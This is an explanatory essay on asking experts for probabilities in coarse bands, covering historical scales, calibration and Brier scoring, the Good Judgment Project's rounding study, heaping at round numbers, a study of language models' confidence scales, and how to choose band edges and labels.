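# Asking experts for probabilities in coarse bands, and checking their calibration

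## Probability judgments and the formats used to collect them

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to express their uncertainty about it in numbers, usually as probabilities. Experts might estimate the chance that a dam fails within fifty years, or that advanced AI leads to human extinction. The organisers can let each expert give any figure from 0% to 100%, or ask them to choose from a short list of ranges, such as 5–20% and 20–40%. Each range is called a band, and the probability at which one band ends and the next begins is a band edge. The choice between bands and finer formats limits how people can use the answers later, including how well they can check them against events.

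The probabilities experts give are subjective. An expert's probability of a war next year expresses how strongly that expert, given what they know, believes the war will happen. The probability of rolling a six can also mean a long-run frequency, because anyone can roll a die a thousand times and count the sixes, but next year happens only once. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces the view of probability as personal belief back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

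A forecaster's probability can be defined by the bets she would accept. Wilks describes the test in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. If she believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/3, she should be equally comfortable on either side of a small bet at odds of 2 to 1 against rain. If she would gladly take one side and refuse the other, she does not believe the probability is 1/3. Two people can pass this test with different numbers for the same event, since they may know different things.

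Organisers turn to experts when data are scarce. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which draws on expert judgments about ice sheets and sea-level rise, names nuclear safety, earthquakes, volcanoes and public health as fields where the most important events are rare and the models are untested. Risk analysts in these fields have relied on expert probabilities for over fifty years. *What is an expert?* adds the conservation of endangered species, climate change and medicine. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* calls for expert judgments of probability in every assessment except standard ones with no unusual uncertainties.

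*Foundational Aspects* treats an expert's probability as a measure of the expert's own uncertainty, not an estimate of some hidden distribution, and so rejects the objection that experts without data are making the number up. That seems right as an account of what the number means, but it leaves open whether the number is any good. O'Hagan reports studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure of, and in some of them perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. He also asked course participants for the probability that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it counted more than 2 million. He used two versions with the questions in different orders, and about 90 people answered each. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average to both. Since question order can affect the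 probabilities people give, the format in which they answer may well affect them too.

### One event in six formats

Suppose a respondent believes there is a 25% chance of measurable rain (at least 0.01 inch, as American forecasters define it) at a particular airport tomorrow. The table shows six ways to ask for this probability and how the respondent would answer each.

| Format | What the respondent sees | Answer from a person who believes 25% |
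|---|---|---|
| Free numeric answer | "Probability of rain tomorrow: ___%" | 25% |
| Slider | A line from 0% to 100% with a movable marker | Marker at or near 25% |
| Verbal phrase | A list running from "almost certain" to "almost certainly not" | "Probably not" |
| Band | Seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95% | 20–40% |
| Odds | "The chance of rain is 1 in ___" | 1 in 4 |
| Outcome ranges | "Divide 100% among these amounts: no measurable rain; 0.01–0.24 inch; 0.25–0.99 inch; 1 inch or more" | 75%, 17%, 6%, 2% |

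A slider yields the same kind of number as a free numeric answer, and counts as one if the line has no bands marked on it. The marker has to start somewhere, and given O'Hagan's findings about first numbers, starting it at 50% could plausibly pull answers towards the middle. The "1 in X" form is mostly useful for very small probabilities, because it avoids a string of zeros after the decimal point. A bookmaker would express 1 in 4 as odds of 3 to 1 against.

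Verbal phrases are the easiest format to use but the hardest to interpret. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a US Weather Bureau note, Stallard complained that some forecasters used "chance" to mean 50% while others used it to mean less than 20%.

Bands and outcome ranges look alike on the page, and people confuse them. A band is a range on the probability scale, and the respondent ticks the one that contains their probability. An outcome range covers values of some other quantity, such as inches of rain, deaths or years, and the respondent spreads 100% of probability over all the ranges on offer. Outcome ranges can also be in percentages. A question about next year's inflation with the options "0–2%" and "2–4%" uses outcome ranges, because the percentages measure inflation. In the rain example, the outcome ranges give more information than the band, because the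 last three entries add up to the 25% chance of rain and also show how likely the respondent thinks a downpour is.

The European guidance lets experts answer with probability bounds, for example "somewhere between 10% and 30%". These resemble bands, but the expert chooses the limits, while the organiser fixes the edges of a band before anyone answers.

### Seven bands, and why organisers choose them

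The bands below are the example scale. Kestin and Soares (2026) used these bands to survey the audience of a public lecture on AI risk in March 2026, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Band | Label | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
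| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers could type any number. They changed to bands to make the question easier for a general audience. Surveys usually use bands because they are easier, and they are also quicker, since ticking a box takes less thought than settling on a figure. Organisers may also want to avoid false precision. Someone who types 37% has probably not ruled out 33%, but a reader may think the person's judgment is more precise than it is.

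Coarse bands lose detail. On the example scale, people who believe 6% and 19% give the same answer, though one thinks the event about three times as likely as the other. A person's answer changes if their estimate moves from 19% to 21%, but not if it moves from 21% to 39%. The problem is worst in the lowest band, where "under 5%" covers both 4% and one in a million. For a catastrophe, those two beliefs could justify very different policies.

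To calculate with banded answers, analysts commonly replace each one with the midpoint of its band, a method called midpoint coding. The respondent's belief in a 25% chance of rain is then recorded as 30%.

### Where stepped scales came from

Weather forecasters were early users of numerical probabilities in forecasts. Wilks credits Cleve Hallenbeck with perhaps the first recognisably modern description of such forecasts, in 1920. Hallenbeck's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued forecasts for the Pecos Valley. Trials followed in the 1950s, and in 1965 the Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities across the United States. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1984) describes the field as unique in having very large sets of forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail.

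In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

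Kent and a colleague first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave this up because the evidence could not support such sharp distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps:

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 |
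| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 |

These are effectively probability bands, but they leave gaps in the scale, so an analyst who put the probability at 15% would have found no phrase to fit. Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others attacked it for giving language a bogus precision. According to an editor's note on a later reprint of Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify did not prevail. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

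Consumer researchers wanted to predict purchases, but asking households whether they "planned" to buy a car missed those who had no plan but might buy one anyway. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) describes a trial in a Detroit suburb in November 1963, in which 192 households rated their chances of buying on an eleven-point card, from 10 ("absolutely certain to buy") down to 0. Only the middle point had a numerical label, "50-50", and answers clustered there. Juster doubted that so many households really had a 50% chance of buying. He thought that many were unsure and chose the one option they could easily understand.

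For a larger survey in July 1964, drawn from a random sample of about 800 households, the designers gave every point both a phrase and a number, such as "Probable (7 in 10)". Answers no longer piled up at the middle. The second group also had a longer introduction and some practice questions, which may have contributed to the change, but the comparison suggests that part of the pattern in the Detroit answers came from the card.

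Juster treated each point on the scale as the middle of an interval, so a 9 stood for anything from 85% to 95%. Answers of zero were harder to code. For refrigerators and other household goods, coding them as 2.5% made people's average probability look too high compared with what they later bought, and coding them as exactly 0 made it look too low. Most households had answered zero or close to it, so a small change in how zero was coded shifted the average.

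### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A single forecast is hard to grade, so grading requires a set of forecasts. Sangster and Manker (1986) remark in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* that a 40% forecast is both right and wrong whether or not it rains.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Weather researchers often call this reliability. Resolution is how well a person's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution, for example by giving a 50% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on half of all days.

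The Brier score combines the two. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The table below shows rain forecasts from three invented forecasters for the same six days. It rained only on the last three. Each cell gives the forecast, then its squared error.

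| Day | Rain? | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 50% → 0.25 | 25% → 0.0625 | 5% → 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 50% → 0.25 | 25% → 0.0625 | 5% → 0.0025 |
| 3 | No | 50% → 0.25 | 25% → 0.0625 | 5% → 0.0025 |
| 4 | Yes | 50% → 0.25 | 25% → 0.5625 | 5% → 0.9025 |
| 5 | Yes | 50% → 0.25 | 100% → 0 | 95% → 0.0025 |
| 6 | Yes | 50% → 0.25 | 100% → 0 | 95% → 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.25** | **0.125** | **0.1525** |

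Anna gave every day a 50% chance of rain, and it rained on half of them, so she is calibrated but has no resolution. Ben gave 25% to four days, and it rained on one of them. He gave 100% to two days, and it rained on both. He is also calibrated, and his resolution makes his score half of Anna's. Cara sorted the days into the same two groups as Ben, so her resolution equals his, but she is not calibrated, because it rained on a quarter of the days to which she gave 5%. Most of her score comes from day 4.

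The score equals the uncertainty in the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution. With rain on half the days, the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The credit is the average squared difference between the rain frequency in each of a forecaster's groups and the overall frequency, with each group weighted by its share of the days. For Ben and Cara this is (4/6) × (0.25 − 0.5)² + (2/6) × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.125. The penalty is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the rain frequency in each group. It is zero for Ben and 0.0275 for Cara, so her score is 0.25 + 0.0275 − 0.125 = 0.1525.

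Six days of forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. The Philadelphia forecasters in Stallard's experiment issued rain probabilities four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965, mostly in steps of 10 percentage points. Among 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, it rained 10% of the time when they said 10%, 33% when they said 30%, 61% when they said 60%, and 80% when they said 80%. They were somewhat overconfident when they said 90%, as it rained 83% of the time.

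As the forecasters looked further ahead, their calibration remained fairly good on average, but their resolution fell sharply. Stallard compared them with someone who always gives the long-run frequency of rain for that time of day. The forecasters' squared error was 53% lower for the afternoon immediately ahead, but only 5% lower at 36 to 48 hours. Nearly all of that decline in their advantage came from poorer resolution. Stallard concluded that beyond 36 hours, the average forecaster could not tell probabilities apart to within 10 points either way anywhere between 40% and 100%. He recommended giving the public forecasts for that period in 20-point steps from 20% to 80%, and keeping the 10-point steps for the day ahead.

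## How much accuracy coarse bands lose

Coarse steps discard some of what people know when they can make finer distinctions than Stallard's forecasters could at long range. The Brier score can measure this loss.

### The cost of recording a midpoint

Suppose a calibrated forecaster believes that an event has probability *p*, and ticks a band whose midpoint is *m*. If an analyst then records *m*, her expected Brier score is

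*p*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *p*)*m*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *m*)²

An expert would expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) if the analyst recorded her exact belief *p*. Recording the band's midpoint *m* instead adds an expected penalty of (*p* − *m*)². On the example scale, a 25% belief in rain and a 39% belief are both recorded as 30%, which adds 0.0025 for the first and 0.0081 for the second.

The average cost across a band depends on where people's beliefs lie within it. If they lie evenly across a band of width *w*, the gap *x* between belief and midpoint runs from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, and the average of its square is

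(1/*w*) × ∫ *x*² d*x* (from −*w*/2 to *w*/2) = *w*²/12

With *N* equal bands covering the whole scale, *w* is 1/*N* and the loss in accuracy is 1/(12*N*²), so doubling the number of bands cuts the loss to a quarter. The last column below compares the loss with 0.167, the expected score of a calibrated forecaster who gives exact answers and whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Equal bands | Width of each | Average added Brier score | Increase over exact answers |
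|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33.3 points | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 14.3 points | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 101 | 1 point | 0.000008 | 0.005% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few bands. Going from two bands to three reduces the loss almost seven times as much as going from seven to 101. Poor calibration can easily add more loss than either change removes. Cara, the miscalibrated forecaster in the earlier rain example, lost 0.0275 this way, about 16 times the average loss from using seven equal bands.

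If beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the example scale's seven unequal bands add an average of 0.0026 to the expected Brier score. That is about 50% more than seven equal bands would add, because the scale's three middle bands are 20 points wide. The scale loses less accuracy than equal bands when most beliefs are near 0% or 100%, where its bands are only 5 points wide. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance expects a Brier score of 0.0099 if she reports exactly 1%. Seven equal bands would turn her answer into 7.1% and make her expected score 38% worse. The example scale would turn it into 2.5% and make her expected score only 2% worse.

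Rounding percentages to the nearest ten worsens a calibrated forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.0008 on average. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects that it loses half the information, which is true in the sense that it keeps one digit out of two. Lewis's other objection, that rounding errors multiply when probabilities are multiplied, matters more to anyone who combines estimates this way. If an expert gives 6% to each of three steps towards an outcome, the example scale records each as 12.5%, and the product comes out nine times too high. Lewis recommends giving the precise figure and stating separately how resilient it is, meaning how far new evidence would be likely to move it.

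The Brier score treats a gap of 2.4 points the same way everywhere on the scale. The logarithmic score does not. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened and charges minus its natural logarithm, in units called nats. The expected cost of recording *m* for a belief of *p* is then

*p* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*))

For small gaps, the expected loss in log score is roughly (*p* − *m*)² divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the divisor shrinks towards zero at both ends of the scale. Recording a 0.1% belief as 2.5% loses about 0.021 nats. Recording a 50% belief as 52.4%, an equal shift, loses about 0.0012 nats, one eighteenth as much. The expected Brier loss is 0.0006 in both cases. The Brier score is therefore little help in deciding whether a lowest band of "under 5%" is acceptable to an organiser who cares about the difference between 1 in 1,000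 and 1 in 40.

### What rounding did to 888,328 forecasts

These calculations assume that forecasters are calibrated and that their beliefs are evenly spread, but neither may be true of real forecasters. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss on real forecasts. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They covered 888,328 forecasts from 2011 to 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each of the 1,832 forecasters had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. Most were American men, their average age was 40, and more than half had postgraduate training.

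All of them had given free numeric answers. Friedman and colleagues replaced each answer with the midpoint of the band it fell in, then recalculated the Brier scores. They chose sets of bands to match the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty:

- Two bands stood for phrases such as "we judge", which tell a reader only that a claim is more likely true than false.
- Three bands stood for low, moderate and high confidence.
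- Seven equal bands stood for a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".
- Seven unequal bands followed the 2015 guidelines of the US Director of National Intelligence, in which "remote" means 1–5%, "even chance" means 45–55% and "almost certain" means 95–99%.

In the unequal version, the end bands included forecasts of 0% and 100%, so those bands are almost the same as the ends of the example scale.

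The researchers calculated one score per question for each group of forecasters, because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and treating all 888,328 forecasts as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. They then worked out the percentage change that rounding caused in each score. The table gives the mean change across questions, with the median in brackets.

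| Group | Mean score before rounding | 2 bands | 3 bands | 7 equal bands | 7 unequal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

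All of these losses were statistically significant except two under seven equal bands: the 1.9% mean for all forecasters and the 0.2% median for untrained individuals. For most people, a sensible seven-band scale lost very little. A 0.7% loss takes a score from 0.153 to about 0.154. Two or three bands lost far more, and more than we would expect from the arithmetic for evenly spread beliefs. This is partly because 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, far from the midpoint of a wide band. Also, with two bands, a forecast of exactly 50% sits on the edge between them. The researchers moved these forecasts up or down at random, so they became 25% or 75%.

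Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most accuracy. Rounding to two bands made their scores more than six times as bad on average, partly because the loss is measured as a percentage. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Two-band rounding turns the 2% into 25% and the score into 0.0625, which is 156 times as large, though both are good scores. The median loss is a fairer guide to a typical question, and for superforecasters it was still 10.2% with seven equal bands. With the seven unequal bands it was 1.7%, so the difference came from where the band edges were.

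Friedman and colleagues also broke the losses down by position on the scale, using seven equal bands. The table again gives means with medians in brackets, and a negative number means that rounding improved the score.

| Forecasts | All, Brier | Superforecasters, Brier | All, logarithmic | Superforecasters, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% and 86–100% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |
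| 15–28% and 72–85% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) | 3.5% (3.7%) | 9.9% (9.4%) |
| 29–42% and 57–71% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 1.6% (1.7%) | 4.4% (3.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) | 0.9% (0.8%) | 1.2% (0.7%) |

In theory, the logarithmic score should penalize rounding most at the ends of the scale. For superforecasters it did, although the 70.4% mean was not statistically significant. For the forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme answers improved the logarithmic score, probably because those answers were overconfident. If someone says 1% about events that happen 5% of the time, rounding to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands changes her answer to 7.1%. Her expected logarithmic loss, relative to answering 5%, falls from 0.041 to 0.004 nats. Coarse bands can therefore accidentally help overconfident people, but they do the most damage to people whose extreme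 answers are reliable. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy especially on very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results much better than everyone else's.

To test whether people can make fine distinctions only about events that are nearly settled, the researchers separated out 109,240 easy forecasts, which gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% within two weeks of a question closing. They divided the rest into three equal groups by the time left until the answer was known. The results were broadly the same in every group. However, the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, so the study doesn't show how finely people can judge events years or decades away. Coarse bands may lose less accuracy at those distances if people's resolution falls, as it did for Stallard's weather forecasters.

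Coarse answers can also hide disagreement between experts, which no accuracy score for a single forecaster will reveal. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) give an example in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an earlier draft of the study. In 2011, the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. When Obama pressed for numbers, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60% and another official said 95%. Morell explained that the agency's mistaken estimates about Iraqi weapons had made him more cautious. Seven equal bands would have separated the two estimates, but two bands split at 50% would not.

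### Round numbers, and 50% as "I don't know"

A free numeric scale offers 101 whole percentages, but people use only some of them. In the Good Judgment Project data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10% and another 25% were other multiples of 5%, a pattern called heaping. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counted how many different values each forecaster used over a year. The average was 22 in the second year of the project and 30 in the third and fourth. For comparison, there are 21 multiples of 5% from 0% to 100%.

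Many respondents round free numeric answers to the nearest 5%, so they choose among about twenty values instead of seven bands. This rounding raises a calibrated forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.0002, so it does little harm by itself. Some people do use finer steps well. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made the answers significantly less accurate.

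Heaping does more harm when people have to fit their round numbers into bands. Every edge on the example scale is a multiple of 5%, so someone whose estimate is 20% could tick either 5–20% or 20–40%. The analyst will record the band's midpoint, 12.5% or 30%, for a loss of 0.0056 or 0.01, which is two to four times the average loss for the scale. The *w*²/12 formula leaves this out because it assumes that beliefs are spread evenly across each band.

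The heap of answers at 50% is a different problem, because some people who answer 50% may not mean it, as Juster suspected of his Detroit households. A respondent with no view may choose 50% because it seems neutral, or because people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that anything could happen. These answers can greatly raise the average for a rare event. Suppose 80 people believe an event has a 5% chance, and another 20 have no view and answer 50%. The mean is then 14%, nearly three times what everyone with an opinion believes, though the median is still 5%.

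Coarse bands can still mix people who believe the chances are even with people who do not know. Both could choose the 40–60% band on the example scale, which is labelled "Roughly a coin flip". Organisers can add a separate "don't know" option, or ask everyone who answers 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or are simply unsure. Without one of these, an analyst cannot separate the two groups afterwards, however fine the scale.

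### Is rounding afterwards the same as asking in bands?

The Good Judgment Project did not assign people at random to different answer formats, so Friedman and colleagues could only simulate coarse answers from forecasts that people had typed as numbers. Those people might have thought about the questions differently if the project had offered them seven bands.

Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts have to work out where their judgment falls on the number line before they can choose the right phrase, so the rounding imitates what analysts already do. They also point out that nobody can score a phrase like "high confidence" without knowing whether its author meant 70% or 90%, which makes a randomised comparison of words and numbers hard to interpret.

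The second reply does not apply to numerical bands, because their edges are stated and an analyst can score them at their midpoints. The first reply is plausible for practised forecasters but less so for someone answering a survey. A person who only has to choose between 5–20% and 20–40% can stop thinking once the choice is clear, and may never arrive at a number. The labels on the bands may also influence the choice, as the labels on Juster's cards seem to have done.

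An experiment could settle whether rounding numeric answers is a good stand-in for asking in bands. Researchers would give the same questions to two randomly chosen groups, one answering in bands and the other on a free numeric scale. Once the outcomes are known, they would score the banded answers, the numeric answers, and the numeric answers rounded to the same bands. If the banded answers score about as well as the rounded ones, rounding is a good stand-in. If they score worse, asking in bands has reduced accuracy by more than rounding does. If they score better, bands may have improved people's judgment.

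Such an experiment would need very many questions, as would any attempt to show that extra digits are worthless. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bands at which the typical loss from rounding was no longer statistically significant. This number averaged 6.1 across 375 questions and exceeded seven for 42% of them. When they repeated the analysis for individuals, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 bands. Their simplest regression estimates that an average forecaster outside that group needed between three and four.

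Rounding can cause a real loss of accuracy that is too small to detect, so we can't conclude that ordinary forecasters can tell only three or four levels of probability apart. If a calibrated person's beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a researcher would need her answers to about 250 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from rounding to two bands, at the 5% significance level. For seven equal bands, the researcher would need about 3,000. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem. People who had answered more questions needed more bands, but the researchers could not tell how much of this came from experience and how much from having more data. Forecasters with an hour's training in probability also needed more bands, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

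If events that someone rates at 25% happen more often than events she rates at 5%, the finer distinctions between those ratings can't all be meaningless. Events she rates at 15% must differ in frequency from at least one of the two groups, though there may be too little data to show which.

### Measuring precision by adding noise

Another weakness of rounding as a test of precision is that equal steps in probability can mean very different things. Five-point bands put 96% and 99.99999% next to each other, just as they do 51% and 55%. Yet someone who says 96% expects to be wrong once in 25 times, while someone who says 99.99999% expects to be wrong once in ten million.

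The blogger niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, proposes measuring precision in log-odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and if we take their logarithm in base 2, one unit (a bit) doubles the odds. Moving from 50% to 67% is one bit, and so is moving from 99.9% to 99.95%. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each forecast to log-odds.
2. Add a small random amount to each one, up to a chosen limit.
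3. Convert the results back to probabilities and score them with the logarithmic rule, repeating this many times and averaging.
4. Raise the limit until the average score becomes noticeably worse.

The less noise it takes to spoil the score, the more precise the forecasts were. The main advantage of adding noise over rounding is that the score gets steadily worse as the noise grows. With rounding, the score of a small set of forecasts can improve by luck. For example, a forecast of 75% for an event that happened scores better if rounding moves it to 77%. Rounding heavily enough also turns every forecast into 50%, which improves the scores of people who were doing worse than chance. When niplav applied the noise method to real forecasts, those from prediction markets came out more precise than those from surveys.

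However, adding noise to log-odds lowers the expected logarithmic score of any set of forecasts, even one that contains no information. Someone who answers 50% to every question loses about 0.06 nats per question if noise moves each answer one bit up or down at random. So a steadily falling score does not prove that the digits meant anything, and "noticeably worse" needs a benchmark. niplav suggests comparing the fall with the one that the same noise would cause for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

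Organisers can use a simpler test if they only want to know whether the detail within a band is worth collecting. They take all the numeric answers between, say, 5% and 20%, shuffle them among the questions that received them, and recalculate the score. Shuffling will usually make the score worse if the difference between 6% and 19% carried information, and will make no difference on average if it didn't. The test uses the same bands as the survey, so it measures what those bands would discard, but it still needs plenty of questions with known answers.

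### Confidence scales for language models

Researchers can easily test response formats on language models, because they can have a model answer the same question on as many scales as they like. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three sets of test questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model had to answer a question and then state its confidence as a whole number on a scale whose maximum the researchers varied from 5 to 100.

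On the 0–100 scale, the models' answers clustered on a few values far more than people's do. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

All six models were better calibrated on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers fell from about 0.13 to 0.10 across the six. On a 0–5 scale, the gap was 0.14, larger than on either of the other scales. Confidence on the 0–20 scale also better separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability on the questions. A seventh model, which the researchers tested only on this point, showed the same pattern.

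Much of the apparent gain in calibration on the 0–20 scale may come from how Dai and Wang grouped the answers. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers by confidence into groups that normally had equal widths. The answers were so heaped that most landed in one or two groups. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. When the researchers instead used groups with equal numbers of answers, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048. The shorter scale's advantage for LLaMA-4-Maverick also shrank, from 0.033 to 0.003.

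Even if the 0–20 scale's advantage for models is real, there is little reason to expect it in people. Dai and Wang attribute the models' clustering on certain numbers to how often those numbers appear in the training text. In the two models whose internal probabilities they examined, multiples of five accounted for more than 92% of the probability among the most likely answers on the 0–100 scale, but less than 70% on the 0–20 scale. People also like round numbers, but they choose them out of habit, to save effort or to signal that an answer is approximate. A scale that ends at 20 might confuse someone who thinks in percentages. Dai and Wang note that research on rating scales found five to seven categories best for people, whereas 21 worked best for the models. The tasks also differ, since the models judged whether answers they had just given were correct, while an expert in a survey usually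 judges whether something will happen.

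## Choosing band edges and labels, and asking about very small probabilities

Friedman and colleagues rounded real forecasts into seven well-placed bands, and most forecasters lost very little accuracy, so choosing the number of bands is rarely the hard part of designing a scale. The designer still has to decide where to put the edges, whether to label the bands with words, and what to offer people who have no view. These choices can change the answers, and they matter most when the event is rare.

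### How many bands, and where the edges go

Equal bands suit a questionnaire whose answers could fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, but the answers to many questions about risk span a narrower range. If nearly everyone believes the chance is below 20%, nearly all the answers fall into the lowest two of seven equal bands. Organisers can find this out in advance by running a pilot in which twenty or thirty people type any number they like. The bands should be narrowest where the pilot answers cluster.

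The people who will use the results may need a band edge at a particular probability. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards at any plant with more than a 1% chance of a serious accident. She can count the experts who think a plant is over the limit if there is an edge at 1%, but not if the lowest band is "under 5%".

The top of that lowest band usually deserves the most thought, because "under 5%" covers very different beliefs. For an accident that would kill a million people, a 4% chance implies 40,000 expected deaths and a 1 in a million chance implies one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Rose Hadshar and the institute report tournament medians as low as 0.0004% for extinction risks.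 All of these medians would fall in the lowest band of the example scale.

If two bands meet at a round number such as 20%, people whose estimate is exactly 20% could tick either one. Labelling the bands "5% to just under 20%" and "20% to just under 40%" tells them which to tick, but coding each band as its midpoint still records their 20% as 30%. Organisers can instead put the edges at numbers few people would choose, such as 7% and 15%, so that 5%, 10% and 20% all fall well inside a band. Unusual edges make the results harder to compare with older surveys, so anyone repeating a survey should normally keep its original edges.

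### What the range on offer tells respondents

Respondents also learn from the options. In an experiment that Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published in 1985, German adults reported how much television they watched each day. One group chose from options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's options ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

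The usual explanation is that people assume the researchers know what is normal and have built the scale around it. The middle options then seem to describe a typical viewer, and people who can't remember exactly how much they watch place themselves relative to that viewer.

A respondent with only a vague sense that a catastrophe is unlikely could use probability bands in the same way. On the example scale, she might tick the second band from the bottom, 5–20%, as a fairly low answer. If the scale instead began with "under 0.001%" and "0.001–0.01%", ticking the second band would give a probability at least 500 times lower, though her belief had not changed. A related tendency, partition dependence, affects people who divide probability among several outcomes.

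Schwarz's respondents were reconstructing a habit from memory, so the effect may be smaller among experts who have already settled on a figure. Organisers can test for it by randomly splitting their respondents into two halves and giving each half a different scale. The scales need to share at least one edge, as the television scales did at two and a half hours. If the shared edge is 5%, the proportion of answers above 5% should be about the same in both halves, and a large difference means the scale is influencing answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 20% of respondents to 30%, an organiser needs about 290 people in each half, and many expert surveys recruit fewer than that in total.

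### Words beside the numbers

Phrases such as "very unlikely" make bands look friendlier, but they are easy to misread without numbers. In 1961, American military planners advised President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. Friedman and colleagues recount that General David Gray, one of the planners, took the phrase to mean "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

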